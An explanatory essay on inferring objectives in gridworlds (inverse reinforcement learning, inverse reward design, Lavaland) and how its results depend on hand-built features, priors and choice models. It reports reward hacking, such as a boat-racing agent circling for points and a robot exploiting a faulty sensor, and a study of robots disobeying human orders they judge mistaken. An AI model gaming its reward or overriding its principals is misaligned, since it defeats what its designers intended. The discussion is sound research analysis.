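# How gridworld results on inferring objectives depend on hand-built features and priors

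## How a machine infers an objective in a gridworld

A gridworld is a small simulated map of square cells in which an agent, usually a computer program, moves one cell at a time. Researchers in artificial intelligence use gridworlds to test programs. The researcher who draws the map also decides what counts as a good route, and a computer can work out the best one exactly, so it is easy to check whether a program has found it.

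Between 2000 and about 2021, researchers used gridworlds to study a problem that also arises outside them. People often fail to write down exactly what they want, and a machine that pursues a badly written objective can do harm that nobody intended. It would help if the machine could infer the intended objective from an imperfect clue, such as a flawed instruction, a person's behaviour, or the state in which someone left a room. This seemed to work in a number of small simulations, but the researchers also supplied by hand a list of things a person might care about, a set of candidate objectives, a simulator of the world, and a theory of how people choose. To see how much those inputs contribute, we need to know how the inference works, which a map of six cells is enough to show.

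### A decision problem on six cells

An example gridworld has two rows of three cells. A person starts in the top left cell and has to reach the top right cell, where the walk ends. The top middle cell is grass, and the starting cell and bottom row are gravel.

The standard model for such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Its states are the situations the agent can be in, here the six cells. Its actions are the agent's possible moves, here one step up, down, left or right as far as the edges allow. The dynamics determine which state follows from each state and action. Every step succeeds on this map, but on an icy map a step to the right might carry the agent two cells instead of one with probability 0.1, and the dynamics would then be a table of probabilities. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The reward function gives each state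 a number, and the agent tries to maximize the total. Most versions also include a discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t. The example here sets γ to 1, so delay does not reduce a reward's value. A policy assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action.

One could write the reward as a separate number for every cell. It is more economical to build it from features, which are measured properties of a state such as "this cell is grass". Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), assumed a reward of this kind, a linear combination of known features:

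r(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, and each weight in w is how much one feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. The six-cell map needs three features, for gravel, grass and goal, each equal to 1 where it applies and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the weights are −1 for gravel, −4 for grass and +10 for the goal, and the agent collects the reward of every cell it enters. The direct route crosses the grass and earns −4 + 10 = 6. The detour enters three gravel cells before the goal and earns −1 − 1 − 1 + 10 = 7, so an agent with these weights walks around the grass. If the grass weight were −2, the direct route would earn 8, and the agent would cross the grass.

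### Running the problem backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the weights of a reward function from an agent's observed path. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell presented early methods for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They immediately encountered a problem they called degeneracy, which is that any observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions.

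Suppose an observer sees the person take the detour in the six-cell grid and assumes that the person always picks the best route. The detour earns 3w_gravel + w_goal and the direct route earns w_grass + w_goal. The goal weight cancels because it appears in both totals, so the observer can conclude only that the grass weight is no higher than three times the gravel weight. Multiplying every weight by ten gives totals of 70 and 60 and leaves the choice the same. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, as Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) point out for IRL in general in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, because it makes every route equally good.

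A less obvious alternative reward adds 5 for each step down into the bottom row and subtracts 5 for each step back up. Every route from start to goal goes down as often as it comes up, so its total is unchanged, but taken literally, this reward implies that the person enjoys stepping down. This kind of change is called potential shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues the changes to a reward, including shaping, that leave behaviour the same. No amount of observed behaviour can rule these out. The three-feature reward excludes the bonus for stepping down only because it has no feature for the direction of a step, so the choice of features rules out an alternative that the observed walk cannot.

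Whether the leftover ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. If the machine only has to find the best route on the same map, rescaling and shaping are harmless, but the zero reward is not, because it makes reaching the goal no better than any other outcome. On a different map, rewards that were equivalent on the old one can lead to different behavior. Skalse and colleagues note that when the new environment contains very different states from the old one, the learned reward will mostly reflect the algorithm's inductive bias, meaning its built-in preference among explanations that fit equally well.

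Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a related distinction between two uses of IRL. When IRL is used to imitate a person, the inferred reward only has to help the imitation, but when it is used to learn what the person wants, the reward must match their real preferences. Imitation can work well. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a route-preference model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, that improved route quality by 16 to 24%. The gridworld experiments aimed to learn preferences, which is harder.

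### Weighing candidate rewards

Ng and Russell dealt with degeneracy by a heuristic, preferring rewards that set the observed policy as far apart as possible from its rivals. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), gave up on a single answer and computed a probability for every candidate. The tool is Bayes' rule:

P(w | data) ∝ P(data | w) P(w)

The prior P(w) is the probability of a set of weights w before considering the data. The likelihood P(data | w) is the probability that a person with those weights would have behaved as observed. The posterior P(w | data) is the product of the two, rescaled so that the probabilities of all candidate sets of weights add up to 1. These candidates make up the hypothesis space, and a reward outside it can never receive probability.

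The heuristic in Ng and Russell's method can act as an implicit prior. Ramachandran and Amir proved that when the observed policy is optimal and fully known, the method returns the most probable reward under a particular prior, which treats most rewards as likely to be close to zero.

The likelihood requires a theory of choice. If people always chose perfectly, a single slip would eliminate the correct weights, so most of this work assumes Boltzmann rationality, under which a person picks better actions with exponentially higher probability:

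P(a | s, w) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ available in state s. Q(s, a) is the total reward the person would collect by taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of picking the best action approaches 1. To get the probability of a whole walk, Ramachandran and Amir multiply the probabilities of its steps, which assumes that the person's policy stays the same throughout.

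Suppose two candidates have grass weights of −4 and −2, each with a prior of 50%, and the other weights stay as before. At the start the person can step right, onto the grass, or down, towards the detour. Under the first candidate, stepping down is worth 7 and stepping right is worth 6. Under the second, stepping down is still worth 7, but stepping right is worth 8. The observer sees one step down. From this same step, the posterior for the stronger dislike of grass is 62% if the observer assumes β = 0.5, 73% if β = 1, 88% if β = 2, and above 99% if β = 5.

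Assuming a high β badly misleads the observer when the person has made a mistake. If the true grass weight is −2 and the step down was a slip, the observer who assumed β = 5 is now almost certain of the wrong answer, while the one who assumed 0.5 has barely changed its estimate. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove the general result in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

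The Boltzmann rule removes some of the ordinary ambiguity. The all-zero reward now predicts that the person wanders at random, so every purposeful walk is evidence against it. Rescaling the rewards also becomes detectable if the observer already knows β, because a person with more at stake makes fewer mistakes. An observer who doesn't know β can't detect it. The formula contains β and the rewards only as a product, so doubling one while halving the other changes no prediction. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains, estimating β requires a calibration reward, meaning a task for which the observer already knows the person's objective.

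Rawat and Rust give an extreme example of the ambiguity that remains, using a close relative of this rule that economists developed independently. If each action's reward is set to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, the rewards reproduce any behaviour exactly, but they are generally not the true ones.

Enough evidence can still correct a moderately wrong prior when the candidates predict different behaviour. Suppose the observer gives the grass weight of −4 a prior of only 10%. With β = 1, one step down raises it to 23%. Counting only the first step of each walk, three detours raise it to 69% and ten to more than 99.9%. No amount of evidence changes the relative odds of candidates that predict the same behaviour. If one candidate puts the goal at 10 and another at 50, with all else equal, both give the same probability to every step on this map, so after a thousand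 walks their relative odds are the same as in the prior.

### Where the designer enters the formula

A machine needs five things before it can learn anything from its first observation. The first is the set of features φ, which determine which differences between states a reward can reflect. According to *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), Bayesian IRL is usually applied to low-dimensional problems, where the reward is often a linear combination of a few hand-crafted features.

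The designer then chooses which weights to allow. In their gridworlds, Ghosal and colleagues built rewards from the colours of the cells and limited the space of possible rewards to 1,000 points to compute the posterior exactly. The designer also chooses a prior over the allowed weights. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for a designer with no opinion, priors concentrated near zero for worlds where most states have little or no reward, and a prior with peaks at both ends of the scale for planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards.

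The dynamics are the easiest input to overlook because they have no symbol of their own in Bayes' rule. They are part of the calculation of Q, since the value of a step depends on where it leads. Steinhardt and Evans note in an AI Alignment Forum essay that IRL normally takes the dynamics as given in the problem statement. That is reasonable when the data come from a driver parking a car, because a simulator exists, but much less reasonable when they come from video or history books.

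The last component is the choice model behind P(data | w), including the value of β. According to Ghosal and colleagues, earlier work typically either left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it by rule of thumb. Developers who train language models on human feedback use the same exponential rule to fit a reward to people's comparisons of pairs of answers. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that β is still typically a fixed constant there. Skalse and Abate doubt that any choice model will ever be free of misspecification, a mismatch between the assumption and the facts, because a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would settle many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science.

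The same five inputs appear when the evidence is something other than a walk through the grid. In inverse reward design, for instance, the data are a reward function that a designer wrote, and the choice model describes how designers write such functions. The choice model has a special role among the five because a later theorem shows that we cannot separate an imperfect agent's values from its errors using behaviour alone.

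The experiment by Shah and colleagues includes all of these elements on a six-by-six grid. Each cell was grass, rock, water or ordinary ground. Two simulated walkers, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rock, produced ten routes each, and neither could enter water. A program then had to infer the walkers' preferences and the forbidden cells from the twenty routes, without being told which walker had produced which route. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several harmless cells that neither walker had happened to visit.

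The program was given the four terrain features, and the researchers generated the routes with the same kind of exponential choice rule that the program assumed, so its model of the walkers was correct by construction. Nobody had entered the water or the harmless cells, and the program's rule for adding prohibitions determined how it treated these unvisited cells. Someone who looked only at the water would call the inference a success. One way to find out which part of the right answer came from the data, both here and in the more famous gridworld results, is to remove an input or make it wrong and check whether the answer is still right.

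## The Lavaland experiments

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) made the most ambitious claim about recovering a person's real objective from a flawed one. In its opening example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to drive to a target quickly and stay off the grass where it can. Her reward function works well on the lawns and dirt paths she expects, but it gives lava an arbitrary value. When the robot later meets lava, it may drive straight in.

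The robot plans well, but Alice's reward function, the proxy reward, leaves out part of her true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the proxy as evidence about what she wants and interpret it in light of the map she had in mind when she wrote it. They call inferring the true reward from the proxy and this map inverse reward design (IRD). In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a company that builds household robots. The company sets up a warehouse to resemble many different homes, and its engineers adjust the reward function until the robot behaves well there. The final reward function is good evidence about what the engineers want in situations the warehouse contained, but poor evidence about what they want elsewhere.

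### From a written reward to a posterior

IRD assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the training map, as judged by the true reward:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β E[w* · φ(ξ)])

Here w* stands for the true weights, w̃ for the proxy weights, and M̃ for the training map and its dynamics. ξ is a route, and φ(ξ) is the sum of the features along it. The expectation E averages over the routes that a robot following the proxy would take in the training map. The formula uses the Boltzmann rule again, this time for a choice between reward functions instead of steps. It also depends on how the robot responds to a proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer expects the robot to take each route with a probability that rises exponentially with the route's proxy reward.

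The six-cell map from the previous section shows how the agent inverts this rule. Suppose the designer can write only two proxies, with grass weights of −4 and −2, and the robot follows either one without error. The robot takes the detour under the first proxy and crosses the grass under the second. The designer writes −4. If the true grass weight is also −4, the detour is better by one point, so with β = 1 the designer had a 73% chance of writing this proxy. If the true weight is −2, the detour is worse by one point and the chance was 27%. With even prior odds, the posterior for −4 is therefore 73%, the same as after watching a person take one step down. A proxy with a grass weight of −400 would have been equally good evidence, because it produces the same detour.

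These percentages depend on what else the designer could have written. In the general formula, that comparison is the job of a normalizing constant, Z̃(w):

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃) P(w) / Z̃(w), where Z̃(w) = ∫ exp(β w · φ̃) dw̃

φ̃ is the average feature total that a proxy produces in the training map, and the integral runs over every possible proxy. Without the constant, the inference would favour any candidate that makes all routes look good. A candidate with the goal at 50 instead of 10 values the detour at 47 instead of 7, which would make it more than 10¹⁷ times as probable, even though both candidates prefer the detour by one point. Dividing by Z̃ cancels this advantage, because the larger goal raises the value of the alternatives equally.

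Z̃ has one term for each possible proxy, so it has infinitely many terms if the weights can take any value. To compute each term, the agent must solve a planning problem to find out how a robot would behave with that proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. Sample-Z draws a limited number of proxies at random, works out the behaviour each one produces, and adds up the resulting terms. It also includes the candidate w itself among the proxies, which improved the results. In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) suggests that this helps because the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials, and no proxy leads to behaviour that scores higher under w than the behaviour w itself produces. The agent still has to solve a new planning problem for every candidate it considers.

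MaxEnt-Z replaces the integral over proxies with an integral over routes through the training map, raised to the power β. The agent works out how a robot would behave in the training map under the proxy, then runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as if it had watched β demonstrations of that behaviour. Greater trust in the designer is therefore equivalent to more simulated demonstrations. Because this version of IRD is IRL on simulated demonstrations, it also cannot distinguish between rewards that predict the same routes.

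### Four versions of one map

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in a gridworld called Lavaland, which has four types of terrain: target, grass, dirt and lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map added 5% lava and kept the same ratio of dirt to grass (66.5% to 28.5%). A robot running IRD computed its posterior over reward functions from the proxy and the training map. It then crossed the test map by risk-averse planning, choosing the route that does best under the worst reward function still considered possible. The researchers compared it with a robot that maximized the proxy as written, and scored each method by the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

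The first condition tests for side effects, or harm that the designer forgot to penalize. The robot has a ready-made indicator for each of the four terrains, including lava. The designer's proxy trades off a short route against time on the grass. The training map contains no lava, so any weight on the lava indicator would have produced the same behaviour there.

The second condition tests for reward hacking, the exploitation of a loophole in a reward function. For example, a program playing a boat-racing game circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. In Lavaland the loophole is a faulty sensor. The robot has two sensors, each with indicators for grass, dirt and target. They always agree in training, but on the test map the first registers lava as a target and the second registers it as grass. Hadfield-Menell explains that the proxy uses only the first sensor, so a robot that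 follows the proxy literally heads for the lava if the lava is closer than the real target. The training map gives an IRD robot no reason to prefer either sensor, and risk-averse planning sends it to a cell that both identify as a target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that these two conditions are unrealistic, because they give the robot indicators for terrain that nobody planned for. In the other two conditions, the robot instead receives 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a Gaussian distribution whose mean and variance depend on the terrain. The researchers chose a proxy reward of +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and gave it to the robot in two ways.

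In the raw-observation condition, a linear regression fitted to 1,000 samples of the three familiar terrains predicts the chosen values from the 50 numbers. It also produces an arbitrary value for lava. In the classifier condition, a program classifies each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy puts its weights on the classifier's output. The classifier has no category for lava, so it classifies lava as one of those three.

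### What the robots did

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present the results as a bar chart, without percentages in the text. In both conditions with indicators, the IRD robot touched lava less often than the literal robot, and they describe the avoidance as reliable. The raw-observation results were essentially the same. This is the most impressive of the four outcomes, because the robot avoided lava without an indicator for it. Rewards that would implicitly penalize lava fit the training map as well as the proxy did, and the robot planned for the worst of them. The researchers had picked its planning method after comparing variants on the first two conditions.

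The classifier condition was much harder for every method. The chart's vertical scale ends at 40% of runs for the two indicator conditions and at 80% for the other two. The literal robot did worse because a test map contains several lava cells, and the classifier had a good chance of labeling at least one of them a target. The robot would then seek out lava instead of just failing to avoid it.

The IRD robot also did worse, because the proxy's behaviour in the training map now depended on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the 50 numbers. The inference therefore had to find a linear reward that reproduced this behaviour and also estimate the uncertainty in that reward. With raw observations the proxy was already linear, so finding such a reward was much easier. The weak result matters because, in the story that motivates the method, Alice trains a classifier to identify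 each type of terrain and defines her reward on its output.

The score is also limited because it records only whether a robot touched lava, not whether it reached the target or kept off the grass. A robot that never moved would have a perfect score. Low lava contact is good evidence that the robot was cautious about unfamiliar terrain, but only weak evidence that it had inferred what Alice wanted.

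### Who wrote the reward functions

Alice is fictional, and no human designer took part in the experiment. The researchers drew the proxy uniformly at random in the first two conditions and set its values themselves in the last two. The random draws fit poorly with the theory, since IRD can learn from a proxy only because a designer chose it for the behaviour it produces. A randomly drawn proxy could as easily reward grass as penalize it. The mismatch would hardly affect the lava score, because the training map contains no evidence about lava whichever proxy is drawn. The first two conditions therefore did not test whether the formula describes how designers choose.

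NIPS reviewers raised related concerns in their published reviews of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). One recommended acceptance but called the test problems "simple toy MDPs" and asked for a real-world task in which a human supplies the reward. Another asked how to handle the prior, which the draft had not addressed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list as a limitation that their model treats the designer's mistakes as independent, whereas a real designer may have a systematic bias. They planned studies with human subjects.

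Hadfield-Menell later reported such studies. In one, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set reward weights in a modified Lavaland with five terrain types. They wrote either a separate reward for each of five maps or one reward for all five. The researchers used IRD to combine the separate rewards into a single estimate. They then measured regret, the reward lost compared with the best route, on 100 new maps. Separate rewards led to lower regret and took less time to write. Applying IRD to the shared reward also reduced its regret, but not to the level of the separate rewards.

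This is better evidence than the original experiment, because people wrote the proxies and regret takes the whole reward into account. But the researchers wrote the true reward, showed each participant the route it produced, and asked for weights that would reproduce that route, so the participants were not expressing their own wishes. A study with 60 people and a simulated robot arm used the same procedure and had similar results.

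IRD assumes that the reward the designer writes leads to near-optimal behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call this assumption restrictive, and it does not hold in their test environments. For example, they describe a traffic controller rewarded for average speed, which could lead vehicles to block the on-ramps of a highway. If that happened in the training environment, an IRD agent would take the blocked ramps as evidence of what the designer wanted. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead correct the proxy reward using preferences between pairs of routes, although they too simulated the people, with an exponential choice rule. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a method that trains the agent against a set of proxies that correlate well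 enough with the true reward, without trying to infer the true reward itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, and they expect that it will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. They note that IRD has to solve planning problems during inference, which limits it to small environments. They also expect IRD to fail unless the prior gives some probability to a reward close to the true one. When rewards are linear, whether such a reward exists depends on the features, and they doubt that one would exist if Lavaland encoded its terrain as RGB colour values.

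## Features: what the agent is able to want

A reward of the form w · φ(s) can distinguish two cells only if their features differ. Suppose that on the six-cell map, grass and gravel both count as "ground", so the only features are ground and goal. The direct route crosses one ground cell and the detour crosses three. If the ground weight is negative, the direct route is better. If it is positive, the best plan is to wander forever and never reach the goal, and if it is zero, the two routes are equally good. No weights make the detour the single best route, so an observer who sees someone take it every day can explain it only as indifference or error. Observing more walks will not help, because no candidate reward includes a dislike of grass.

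Linear rewards have another limit. If a cell's features are the average of two other cells' features, its reward must be the average of their rewards, whatever the weights. In Lavaland, these two limits determine whether the robot can be at all uncertain about the reward of lava.

### The lava indicator

In the simplest Lavaland condition, the robot had an indicator for lava, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call convenient. The training map gives no information about that indicator's weight. If the prior treats the weights as independent and lets each range from −10 to +10, the posterior for the lava weight still covers that range after training. The robot plans for the worst case, a lava weight near −10, so it walks around the lava.

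Suppose the lava indicator is removed, while the other three indicators, the proxy, the map and the inference stay the same. A lava cell then has 0 for target, dirt and grass, so it earns 0 under every candidate. If the designer values the target at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2, lava ranks below dirt but above grass, and the robot will cross lava to avoid grass.

The indicator doesn't encode that lava is bad, since this prior gives a lava weight of +10 the same probability as −10. But it lets the candidates have different lava weights, and the pessimistic planner avoids lava because those weights differ.

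### What the fifty numbers keep

In the raw-observation condition, the designer no longer has to think of lava in advance. But the 50 numbers for a lava cell still come from a different distribution than those for the three safe terrains, which lets the IRD robot treat lava as unfamiliar.

The three familiar terrains, dirt, grass and target, have average feature vectors that span at most three of the 50 dimensions. If lava's average vector points in a random direction, on average only about 6% of its squared length will lie in those three dimensions. The training map provides little evidence about weights in the other 47, except through random variation among cells of the same terrain. Candidate reward functions that assign similar rewards to dirt, grass and target can therefore assign very different rewards to lava.

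Suppose instead that lava's features are exactly halfway between those of dirt and target. Then every weight vector that gives dirt +0.1 and target +1 gives lava

r(lava) = ½(0.1) + ½(1) = +0.55

The candidate reward functions do not differ, however many dimensions there are, and the robot prefers lava to dirt. In practice, the IRD posterior constrains only behaviour, so it does not fix the values of dirt and target this precisely. But any candidate that gives the target a higher reward than dirt also gives lava a higher reward than dirt, so planning for the worst candidate gives the robot no reason to go around the lava.

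Adding one feature that equals 1 on lava and 0 on the familiar terrains would be enough to change this. Lava's reward would then be 0.55 plus an unknown weight. If that weight can be anywhere between −10 and +10, the worst case is −9.45, so the robot stays away. Whether the 50-number condition succeeds therefore depends on lava having a signature that is not a blend of familiar ones. A robot's camera might well pick up such a signature for real lava, but it might not for thin ice that looks like thick ice.

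Colour coding is a case where the signature fails. In the pictures of Lavaland, the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red. Alice wants rewards of something like +1 for the target, −0.2 for grass and −10 for lava, but no candidate gives these values if each cell's features are its red, green and blue (RGB) values. Pure yellow is pure red plus pure green, so the reward for lava must equal the reward for the target minus the reward for grass. That is 1 − (−0.2) = +1.2, which is higher than the reward for the target, whatever the weight on blue. The example supports Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' doubts about RGB features.

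The encoding also affects the robot's caution. Adding the same constants to every cell's features does not change which route has the highest expected reward, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it can change the risk-averse choice. An option whose features are all zero earns zero under every candidate reward function, so its worst case is zero. Any alternative that scores below zero under even one candidate has a negative worst case, and the robot rejects it. The position of the zero is usually arbitrary, so the researchers had to choose a reference point. They tried the starting cell, the average features of the training behaviour, and a measure of the total reward the map offers. The training average worked best, and they suggest this was probably because the training and test maps were so similar. It also makes the robot default to the kind of terrain it crossed in training,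 so its preference for familiar terrain came partly from this choice of reference point.

### Missing features and superfluous ones

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives a small example of how badly a missing feature can mislead a learner. Five cells in a row have true rewards in the proportions −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. The teacher's best policy is to go right and alternate between the last two cells, for an average of +0.75 per step. The learner's only feature is whether the agent is in the middle cell. This feature does not distinguish the best policy from going left and alternating between the first two cells, which averages −0.75 per step. More demonstrations of the best policy cannot help the learner tell the two apart.

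The teacher can do better by demonstrating a worse policy. Alternating between the middle cell and the one to its right earns an average of +0.25, and the only other deterministic policy that looks the same to the learner earns −0.25.

Haug and colleagues measure the danger with what they call teaching risk. They scale the true weight vector to length 1 and take the length of the part that lies in directions the learner's features cannot capture. The risk is 0 if the learner's features cover everything that matters and 1 in the five-cell example. If the learner matches the teacher perfectly on the learner's own features, the two differ in true reward by at most the teaching risk times the distance between their full feature totals.

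If Alice's true weights are −10 for lava and +1, +0.1 and −0.2 for the other features, a robot with no lava indicator has a teaching risk of 0.995. The missing indicator causes no loss on a map without lava, because every route there has the same value for the hidden feature, but the loss can be large on the test map. The robot could not calculate its own teaching risk, because the calculation requires the true weights.

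Unnecessary features do much less harm. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions with one feature each. On average, about six regions carried any reward. They ran the algorithm with all 64 features and with only the features of the rewarded regions. It needed fewer expert demonstrations with the smaller set, but even with all 64 features it needed far fewer than methods that imitated the expert's actions directly.

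Their theory supports the same conclusion. The number of demonstrations sufficient to guarantee a given accuracy grows slightly faster than the number of features. At 95% confidence, reducing the number of features from 64 to six cuts the number of demonstrations by a factor of about 15.

Abbeel and Ng attribute their advantage over the imitation methods to the compact description of the reward, which the designers supplied. The grid had 16,384 cells, but its rewards were constant within each region, and the features followed the region boundaries exactly. The comparison removed only features with zero weight, so it measures the effect of irrelevant features but doesn't show what happens when a relevant one is missing. For that case, Abbeel and Ng have a theoretical guarantee that the loss is at most proportional to the largest error in any single state. This is reassuring if the features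 miss a slight preference, but if they miss a lava penalty of −10, the guarantee allows a loss on that scale.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the effects of missing and superfluous features. In each round of their simulation, a person who sometimes makes mistakes orders a robot to take one of ten actions. The robot infers the person's preferences from the orders so far and takes the action that looks best, even if that means disobeying. With the correct ten features, it eventually does better than a robot that always obeys. With extra, irrelevant features, it still reaches the same advantage. With features missing, it disobeys too often and can do worse than if it had always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that it is far better to err on the side of too many features.

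This conclusion depends on the extra features varying from the first round, so that the robot can learn that they do not matter. A pessimistic planner on a new map may never get the chance to learn this. Suppose the Lavaland robot also had an indicator for flowers, which nobody minds it crossing and which appear only on the test map. Its posterior for flowers would be as wide as the one for lava, so it would avoid both. Avoiding the flowers would be a mistake, but it would not show up in the robot's lava score.

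### Noticing that a feature is missing

A robot might be able to detect that its features are inadequate by checking whether it agrees with the person's first order, a test proposed by Milli and colleagues. A robot that adopts the weights under which this order is most probable should nearly always agree with it, unless no weights make the ordered action the best one. In their example, three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The middle action is halfway between the others, like lava in the +0.55 example, so its reward is always their average and it can never be the single best choice.

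If people often give orders that no weights can justify, the robot is probably missing a feature. In the simulation, the robot obeyed for ten rounds and counted how often an estimate based on a single order would have agreed with that order. If the two agreed too rarely, the robot kept obeying. This robot earned more than the original one when features were missing, and the same amount when none were.

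*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar idea to people and a real robot arm. The robot estimates β, the reliability of the person's choices, together with the weights on its features. If no combination of those features explains what the person did, only a low β will fit. To separate β from the scale of the rewards, the researchers fix the length of the weight vector at 1.

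Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the participants kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with a high β from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When the participants kept the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the robot's belief spread almost evenly over all candidate weights at the lowest values of β, as it should when no candidate explains the demonstrations well.

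The method failed when the participants started from a different position. They were again protecting their bodies, but some of their paths also stayed clear of the laptop. The robot inferred from one of these demonstrations, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop. As with the halfway lava, the available features could account for something they did not represent. Demonstrations that took the shortest path past the laptop gave low confidence, as they should. Pooling all twelve demonstrations reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

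In a further study, another twelve people corrected the arm by pushing it while it worked. Sometimes they were correcting the angle of the cup when the robot had no feature for it. In those cases, a robot that discounted poorly explained pushes had significantly lower regret than one that learned from every push. When the robot had the relevant feature, the two did about equally well. Discounting a push keeps the robot from learning something false but does not teach the robot what the person wanted. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that a low β may mean that the model of human choice is wrong. They add that a richer set of candidates makes missing features harder to detect, because some wrong candidate will usually fit.

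Neither method would have helped in Lavaland, because both require the missing feature to affect what the person does while the robot is learning, and the training map has no lava. Alice's proxy produces sensible routes on that map, and the robot's RGB features explain them well. The robot would therefore detect no problem, and would then head for the lava on a map that has it.

### Features that are present but wrong

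A feature can also measure something slightly different from what people have in mind. The robot arm's table feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every point of the path. The path that minimizes this sum lowers the cup immediately and then moves it along just above the table. Most participants lowered the cup gradually, so each demonstration looked like a poor attempt to minimize the sum. Bobu and colleagues found that one demonstration was often too little to identify the right weights, but all twelve together were enough.

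Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, ran the most recent tests of wrong features. They study problems with a leader, who sets up an environment, and a follower, who acts in it. The leader must infer the follower's reward from its behaviour to predict how it will respond to changes. In their main test the leader sets the insulation and airflow of a simulated building with eight zones, and the follower controls the heating and cooling. The correct features are the squares of the temperature deviations and control settings. The researchers then gave the inference various wrong sets of features:

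| Features used in the inference | Leader's return (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Correct features | −129.6 |
| Only squares, when the true reward also contains products of two zones' temperatures | −128.4 to −129.5 |
| Three features fixed at wrong weights | −129.9 |
| Two redundant features added | −131.8 |
| Five redundant features added | −130.9 |
| For comparison: a leader that ignores how the follower will respond | −153.2 |

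The errors reduced the leader's performance very little, partly because the three features with wrong weights were the ones the follower's behaviour gave the least evidence about. The method of Kusaka and colleagues deliberately discards directions with little evidence, which is sensible in their task, where the leader observes the follower again after each change to the building. The training data also give no evidence about lava, but its weight matters most on the test map, so a method that discarded it for lack of evidence would ignore the danger.

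Kusaka and colleagues also remark that misspecified features are harmless in discrete environments with one-hot features, where each possible state has its own indicator. In continuous environments, they write, the recovered reward is only as good as the chosen features. Gridworlds are discrete, so they would seem to avoid the problem entirely. Abbeel and Ng similarly noted in 2004 that using one feature for every combination of state and action allows any reward.

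One indicator per cell can express any reward over the cells, but it makes generalization impossible. Evidence that a person avoids grass in one cell has no bearing on grass in the next, and nothing learned on one map carries over to another. Kusaka and colleagues' small discrete game shows a milder form of this problem. The recovered reward had a relatively low correlation with the true one, which they attribute to errors in regions the follower did not visit. Those errors did not mislead their leader, but similar errors could matter in the Lavaland test, which sends a robot somewhere it has not been.

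### Whether a learner could do without them

A defender of the gridworld experiments can reply that every learner needs some representation, so it is unfair to hold the features against them. There is good evidence for the premise. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2022) explains that a well-chosen set of features reduces the human input a robot needs, because it leaves fewer reward functions to consider. If a neural network is trained instead on the raw state, such as the positions of the robot's joints and the objects around it, many different rewards fit the same behaviour. When someone demonstrates moving a cup around a laptop, the network might equally well learn a reward for curved paths. Ruling out such alternatives takes a large and varied set of demonstrations, and the learned reward often fails in situations far from them.

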